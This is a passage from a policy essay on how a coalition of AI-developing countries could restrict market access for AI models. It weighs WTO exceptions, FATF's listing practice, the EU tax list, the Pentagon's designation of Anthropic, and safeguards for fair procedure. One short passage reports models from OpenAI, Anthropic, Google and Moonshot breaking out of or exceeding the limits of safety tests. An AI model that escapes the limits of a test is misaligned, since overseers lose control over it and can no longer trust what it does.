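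Japan's best answer is that tests can miss dangers. An evaluator in Tokyo can test a finished model but can't see how the company trained it, whether the company hid an earlier failure or what it will change next month. If only a competent regulator in Chile could find these things out, conditions in Chile and South Korea differ, and Japan has a reason to treat the two countries differently. This argument is stronger for a frontier model than for shrimp, because an inspector can examine a shrimp boat's nets directly. The argument would fail if the Chilean company let a trusted auditor into its laboratory and Japan still refused the chatbot.

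Japan would also face a stricter test than the United States did over shrimp. A measure to conserve natural resources only has to relate to conservation, but one defended on grounds of public order or human life has to be necessary. Trager and colleagues accept that whether a coalition's controls would pass depends on their design. They expect internationally agreed standards to pass if they work, but without an agreed measure of safety, a coalition would struggle to show that they do.

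A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be harder still to defend. A car with brakes designed by a Chilean model might be as safe as any other, in which case banning it would protect nobody on Japanese roads. Japan would have to argue that the ban reduced danger by pressuring Chile's government. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover how a company makes a product. The shrimp case supports this, but the nets in that case killed turtles directly, whereas using an uncertified model to design brakes might harm nobody.

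The precedents in aviation and finance give less legal support than they seem to. The WTO's services agreement excludes most rights to fly between countries, so WTO judges have not had to decide whether American and European restrictions on airlines are fair. The agreement also has a provision that lets governments protect the integrity of their financial systems. It has no similar exclusion or provision for AI.

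Governments can't stretch the public morals exception very far either. In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled against American tax credits that favoured domestic clean energy products. The United States had argued that the credits protected its morals, including norms against unfair competition and coercion, according to the US trade representative's office. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) reports that the panel rejected this defence. A coalition would need evidence that a model is dangerous, and couldn't rely on moral disapproval of how another country competes in AI.

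### Russia–Traffic in Transit

WTO members can also take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests. For goods, this exception covers nuclear materials, trade that supplies a military, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a similar exception.

After its conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that a WTO panel had no power to examine a security measure. In April 2019 the panel issued the first WTO ruling on the security exception, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. The panel decided it could judge for itself whether there was an emergency, and found that there was.

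Russia won because its restrictions were plausibly linked to that emergency, a standard that the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) called relatively lax. The ruling still set back governments that wanted to decide security questions without review. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* noted that the United States, which had argued against review in its own disputes, might have to rethink its position. In December 2022, other panels rejected the American claim that a global glut of steel and aluminium was such an emergency.

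Trager and colleagues cite the security exception but don't discuss these limits. If Chile's AI regulator had too few engineers, for example, Japan could hardly claim that this was an emergency in its relations with Chile. The exception would work better against a military rival, and better for restrictions on chips than for restrictions on chatbots. A ban on chip exports breaks the rule against export bans, but a government could argue that the chips would supply a foreign military. That argument is weak if the government allows sales of the same chips to the rival as part of trade deals.

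A coalition may not need an exception to withhold its own online models. The services agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers and has no general rule against refusing to serve foreign customers.

### What would make a ban easier to defend

A market-access rule would be easier to defend if it were based on an open international standard. The agreement on technical rules presumes that a product rule based on a relevant international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could set such a standard for AI. The IAIO would have to be open to every WTO member. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a group's standard as international because countries could join the group only by invitation. The same reasoning would probably rule out a standard set by Amodei's coalition of democracies.

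The most useful change would be to let firms qualify individually. The Chilean company could ask an approved auditor to examine its model and laboratory, and sell in Japan if it passed. This would remove Chile's best argument but also reduce the pressure on Chile's government. If Chilean developers sell $100 million of AI services a year to the coalition, and approved firms account for $90 million of that, the ban would cost Chile only $10 million a year in sales. The auditor would also see the company's secrets, which the IAIO plan was designed to keep from foreigners.

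Providing notice and appeal would burden the coalition much less. The coalition could tell a country what was wrong, allow every country the same time to fix it, give written reasons for a refusal and let an independent panel review the decision. In an emergency it could suspend a model at once and hold the hearing within weeks. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 would be a poor example to follow because it gave no explanation.

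Even conditions on individual models raise unsettled questions of trade law. A European Parliament report has called for the EU to bar models whose developers don't follow EU copyright rules, wherever the models are trained. The proposal has no legal force, and *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes its compatibility with WTO rules as an open question.

### Source code and data

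Newer trade agreements include commitments that the older WTO agreements lack. *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023) describes commitments to let data cross borders, not to require companies to store it locally, and not to demand source code as a condition of market access. These commitments all have exceptions for aims such as privacy and consumer protection.

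Japan and Chile both belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which contains all three. If Japan asked for the chatbot's source code before allowing sales, Chile could object, although the clause covers only mass-market software. It is less clear whether the clause protects model weights, because programmers don't write them. Japan could avoid the problem by testing the chatbot through its ordinary interface, but that would reveal less about how the company trained it. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is more practical for safety regulators because it lets them demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection.

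The promise on data could also matter, because Japanese customers can't use a chatbot hosted in Chile without sending it their questions. Japan would have to show that blocking these transfers served a legitimate public aim, restricted data no more than necessary and didn't discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel would apply nearly the same tests.

Trade agreements could also support a safety standard. Meltzer proposes that governments promise to base their AI rules on international standards and work towards recognising one another's audits. If Japan accepted audits from Chile, a company audited in Chile could show that its chatbot was safe without a second inspection in Japan.

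### What a ruling is worth

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. In November 2026, the United States refused for the 102nd time to support a proposal, now backed by 132 members, to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American government says the judges created obligations that members had never agreed to.

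A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the ruling never becomes binding. The United States did this in February 2026 after it lost the clean energy case (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). China had started that case in March 2024 and waited 22 months for the ruling, which the United States blocked less than a month later.

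Some members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead. Japan and Chile have joined this arrangement, so Chile could get a final decision against Japan. The United States has not joined, so if it imposed the same ban and lost, it could appeal the ruling and leave the ban in place. The EU has given itself the power to retaliate when another government blocks a ruling in this way, but Chile buys too little from the United States for similar retaliation to have much effect.

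Even a final ruling may not open a market. After Antigua won the gambling case, the United States kept its ban and moved to withdraw gambling from the services it had agreed to open. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend its obligations to protect American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending. WTO remedies also don't normally cover past losses, so if Chile won after two years, its developer could return to the market but would get nothing for missed sales.

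## Who writes the rules and who is judged

A trade restriction can be lawful and still seem unfair to the countries it hurts. Critics of FATF complain that most countries have no vote on its rules, that it is harder on small outsiders than on its rich members, that politics affects its decisions, and that a listed country has nowhere to appeal. An AI coalition would face the same complaints, and would also have to explain why countries whose companies lead the AI market should decide who else can enter it.

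### Few members, many subjects

FATF has 40 members, made up of 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. South Africa is the only African country among them. More than 200 jurisdictions are expected to follow FATF's rules, and none of the 18 now on the grey list is a member in its own right.

FATF's members decide by consensus, so Iceland, with about 400,000 people, can help block a decision, but Nigeria, with more than 200 million, can't because it isn't a member. FATF admits only countries it considers strategically important, which depends partly on the size of their economies and banking sectors. A poor country therefore can't earn a seat just by following the rules well.

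FATF has begun to give outsiders more of a voice, but only as guests and advisers. Jamaica and Nigeria attended its June 2026 Plenary under their own flags, as guests from their regional bodies. That week FATF also held the first meeting of a Global Strategy Group, in which the chairs of the regional bodies advise FATF's president.

FATF has a practical reason to keep its membership small. If all 200 jurisdictions had to agree, each could block its own listing. Voting would avoid this, but FATF's largest members might then be outvoted on rules for their own banks.

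### Who sells anonymous companies?

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether rich countries follow the rules they press on others. They posed as consultants who wanted to buy shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Criminals can hide behind a shell company if nobody knows who owns it. FATF's rules therefore require governments to be able to find the real owner, and the firms that sell these companies are supposed to check who is buying.

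*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of firms that set up companies for customers. In the first round, around 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 invented customers from different countries and sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 firms. Each email asked how much it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the firm needed. A firm failed if it offered to set one up without asking for any identification.

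About 61 percent of the emails got no answer. Of those answered, 747 got a refusal, 1,418 got a request for identification, and 616 (22 percent) got an offer of an untraceable company.

| Location of the firms | Average number a customer would have to approach to get an untraceable company |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | More than 25 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | About 10 |

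American firms did especially badly. They answered only 660 of 2,996 emails, but 274 of those answers (42 percent) offered a company with no identity check. The table makes the United States look better because it counts unanswered emails as compliance.

Breaking the rules didn't seem to worry many firms. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that mentioning international law in an email had no significant effect overall, while offering to pay extra made firms less likely to comply.

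When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, 10 percent of emails produced an offer of an untraceable company, up from 8.7 percent. They had contacted a different set of firms, so the small rise may mean nothing, but there was no sign of improvement. In both rounds, the researchers counted offers, not completed sales, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

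*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) casts doubt on the grades behind FATF's lists. It compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with FATF's grades for those countries on three relevant Recommendations. Two of the grades didn't significantly predict what firms did, and the third explained less than 4 percent of the variation. FATF gave those grades before it began to rate effectiveness separately, so its newer ratings may be more informative.

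FATF's defenders can reply that tax havens did well because FATF and the United States had pressed them so hard. Findley, Gullo and colleagues think this is probably true. If so, the experiment is evidence that pressure can change what firms do, and that rich countries have faced too little of it. An AI coalition could run a similar test on cloud companies, and should include those in its own members' countries.

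### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. The United States and Britain led the effort to list it, while China and Saudi Arabia at first resisted. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its action plan, but FATF kept it on the list and gave it a second plan to fix other weaknesses. A month later, Indian media reported that India's foreign minister had told party colleagues his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan said this proved India was using FATF for political ends.

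FATF had good reason to act, though India probably did lobby hard. Leaders of militant groups under UN sanctions had lived openly in Pakistan for years. In 2020, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks, of financing terrorism. FATF removed Pakistan from the list in 2022 while India was a member, so India couldn't keep it there forever. Politics may still have affected how closely FATF watched Pakistan and for how long.

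FATF openly acted against Russia for reasons beyond money laundering. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because the invasion of Ukraine "runs counter to FATF's principles", according to FATF's *Russian Federation* page. Russia can't attend meetings or see documents, according to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*. Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership* adds that Russia must still follow the standards and pay its dues, and that it keeps its rights in its regional body.

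Ukraine wanted FATF to go further and blacklist Russia. It argued that Russia was trading arms and fuel with North Korea and linking its banks with Iran's, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*. FATF discussed a Ukrainian proposal in October 2024 but didn't adopt it, according to O'Donoghue's *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*. FATF's president at the time, Elisa de Anda, told AML Intelligence that the suspension was "different than any process of greylisting or blacklisting".

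This distinction helps keep the lists credible with banks. But Ukraine's complaint was partly about financial controls, and the consensus rule let a few members block the proposal whatever its merits.

Russia is preparing for a FATF evaluation in 2028, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). If it is still suspended by then, it won't be present when the other members discuss its ratings.

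### What a listed country can contest

A country can argue its case before the Plenary, but it can't appeal a grade or a listing to an independent court or panel, so the governments that listed it also judge its objections.

A powerful country can protest in other ways. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed its own money laundering list of 23 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The American and Saudi governments objected. The EU's member states then unanimously rejected the list, complaining that the process wasn't transparent and didn't respect the right of listed countries to be heard. The criticism was fair, but a small island state making it alone probably wouldn't have stopped the list.

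### The EU's tax list

Since 2017 the EU has also listed countries outside the Union that it considers uncooperative on tax. It checks whether they share tax information, tax companies fairly and apply international rules against shifting profits to avoid tax. EU members must apply at least one penalty, such as a higher tax on payments to a listed country.

After the October 2026 update, the list has eight entries: American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. All but Russia are small islands or groups of islands.

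The EU doesn't screen its own members for its tax haven blacklist. In March 2019 the European Parliament voted by 505 to 63 for a report that likened several of them, including Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, to tax havens. The EU is also lenient with the United States. It faults American Samoa and Guam for not exchanging financial information automatically, but it has never listed the United States, which hasn't joined the international system for doing this. The United States runs its own system, through which it receives more information than it gives.

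The EU can answer that its members are already bound by tax laws and review one another's tax rules. The list has also brought results. By March 2019, 25 countries and territories had satisfied the EU and another 34 had promised reforms. But Vanuatu's government can still point out that nobody penalises payments to Luxembourg.

### The case for FATF

FATF treats its members more equally than the EU does. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. FATF has since grey-listed members including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. It evaluates every member against the same published standard, using experts from several countries. Regional bodies evaluate many of the non-members.

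FATF can also claim broad consent. Allred and colleagues note that the UN Security Council has endorsed its Recommendations and that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund use them in their own standards. About 180 countries have accepted them. But a country that accepts a rule because it fears being listed hasn't consented very freely, and most countries have never sat on the Security Council.

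FATF's supporters can cite the laws that listed countries have passed, but not a proven fall in money laundering. An AI coalition would start with no results to cite, so it would depend more on whether other countries thought its procedures were fair.

### When the judges' own companies lead the market

Tax havens have long complained that FATF's rules favour London and New York, which compete with them for the same money. The conflict of interest would be greater in AI because the countries that could deny access to chips and models are home to the companies that sell them. A safety rule could protect those companies from competition.

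Suppose a standard costs every developer $40 million a year for testing and security. A company with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it, but a new rival with $200 million would spend 20 percent. The coalition could exempt developers below a compute threshold, but the rival would lose its exemption just as it began to catch up. If the rival's country had no certificate, the rival might not be able to buy the chips.

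According to the German Marshall Fund, Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. All three lead American AI companies. If every company slowed down together, the ones in front would stay ahead.

That doesn't make their concern insincere. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic break-outs, the German Marshall Fund lists models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that went beyond the limits of a safety test. One way to tell whether a rule is protectionist is to look at how much it restricts the leading companies. A standard that stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing its best model would be hard to describe as protecting them.

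### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also use access to punish a company that displeases them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Officials normally use such labels to exclude from defence contracts any supplier that might sabotage or spy on military systems.

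The Pentagon had a reason to worry about depending on Anthropic, because a supplier that can change or restrict its model might do so during a military operation. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company without declaring Anthropic a risk. The designation also pressured other developers to drop similar limits, some of which a safety standard might require.

Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's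 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

An American company could at least make the government defend its decision before judges, but a country that lost its AI certificate might have no court to go to. The country would also have reason to suspect that the coalition's most powerful member had punished it for something other than safety.

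### Who should set the rules for AI?

The United States opposes letting an international body write the rules. In September 2025 a senior White House official told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The German Marshall Fund reports that President Trump considers his own leadership and regulatory authority enough protection against the risks.

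China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 combines this with promises to respect national sovereignty and help developing countries catch up. Li Yan, who works at a Chinese state think tank, calls the UN the "most universal, representative, and authoritative platform" in a volume from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). But Li recommends starting with small groups that can grow into larger mechanisms, as FATF did.

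Zeng and colleagues support the case for the UN with the UN's own figures. Of its 193 members, only seven had taken part in all seven main recent AI governance initiatives, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. Zeng and colleagues object to American export controls, yet they want an international mechanism that could quickly suspend dangerous research, block deployments and restrict flows of money and technology. They therefore accept that denying access can be legitimate if the right body decides.

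China's position also suits its interests. A UN system would make it harder for the United States to organise a coalition against Chinese companies, and China could veto any penalty that needed the Security Council's approval.

The EU supports the UN's work on AI but has written its own rules without waiting for it. Its International Digital Strategy of June 2025 promotes a rules-based digital order that reflects European values, and its AI Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, saying the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. A month later, Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules that he said discriminated against American companies.

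The AI Act holds European developers such as Mistral to the same rules as foreign ones. But few European companies build the most powerful models, so the burden of the rules on systemic risk falls mostly on foreign companies. The EU can fairly call its rules neutral, though American and Chinese companies are also fair in saying that they had little say in writing them.

Many other governments want a forum where they can do more than comply. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. A few months earlier, African governments had put more emphasis on computing power and money in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a $60 billion fund. A coalition that offered only inspections and the threat of a ban would do little to attract these governments.

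### Safeguards and what they cost

The coalition could give seats to states without frontier developers, and the Montreal Protocol is a model for sharing power with them. When the protocol's members can't agree on tighter limits for a chemical, they can adopt them by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developed countries and most of the developing ones.

Suppose an AI coalition had 10 members with frontier developers or chip factories and 30 without. With one vote each, the 30 could always outvote the 10, and the United States would probably not join. If a decision needed a majority of both groups, at least six of the 10 and 16 of the 30 would have to agree, so either group could block a rule the other wanted. The coalition would act more slowly, and the United States might still refuse to let a majority decide how it regulates its own companies.

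The coalition could best answer the charge of a double standard by reviewing its founders the same way it reviews other countries. It could promise not to penalise anyone until it had reviewed its own members and published the results. If it had 12 founders and could review four a year, it would wait three years before its first penalty, which is a long time in AI. It could shorten the wait by reviewing the countries with the leading developers first and giving the others temporary certificates.

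The harder problem is what to do when a founder fails a review. The United States would probably fail an honest one today. If the coalition then cut off American chips and models, it would lose most of its power over everyone else. It could suspend the founder's vote instead, as FATF suspended Russia, but countries that had lost their trade would see that as a much lighter punishment. The best time to fix this is before the coalition starts, by making a working regulator a condition of founding membership, though the coalition might then have to start without the United States.

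Publishing the criteria would be less burdensome than consulting every member. It would make it easier to see when the coalition treats an ally leniently, and individual test questions could stay secret. Consulting every member would slow down revisions, and a great power would lose some freedom to reward allies with chips, which may be why it would resist.

In 2009 the UN Security Council created a form of appeal for people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list, an ombudsperson who reviews their requests to be removed. Under a 2011 rule, anyone the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep them on it or a member refers the case to the full Council. This makes it harder for one government to keep someone on the list, though the five permanent members can still use their vetoes in the Council.

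An AI appeals panel could work in a similar way. The ban could stay in force during the appeal to keep a dangerous model off the market, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days for the ruling. The panel would need to see the evidence, but governments might withhold intelligence or company secrets. The coalition would also need a way to fill vacancies on the panel without every member's approval, to avoid a deadlock like the one at the WTO.

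If penalties had expiry dates, the coalition would have to justify them again to keep them in place. Under FATF's rules, a country stays on the list until members agree to remove it. If a listing instead ended after a year unless members renewed it, one rival couldn't keep a country on the list just by objecting to its removal.

But an expiry date also gives the penalized country's allies a chance to end a justified penalty. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed a month later, although the sanctions remained. An AI coalition could reduce this risk by requiring only a majority vote to renew penalties. In an emergency, it could let a small technical panel suspend a model immediately for 30 days, after which the ban would lapse unless a majority in each group of members voted to extend it. The coalition could then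 act within days without letting a few powerful countries keep a ban in place indefinitely. But either group could let the ban lapse, even if the model was still dangerous.
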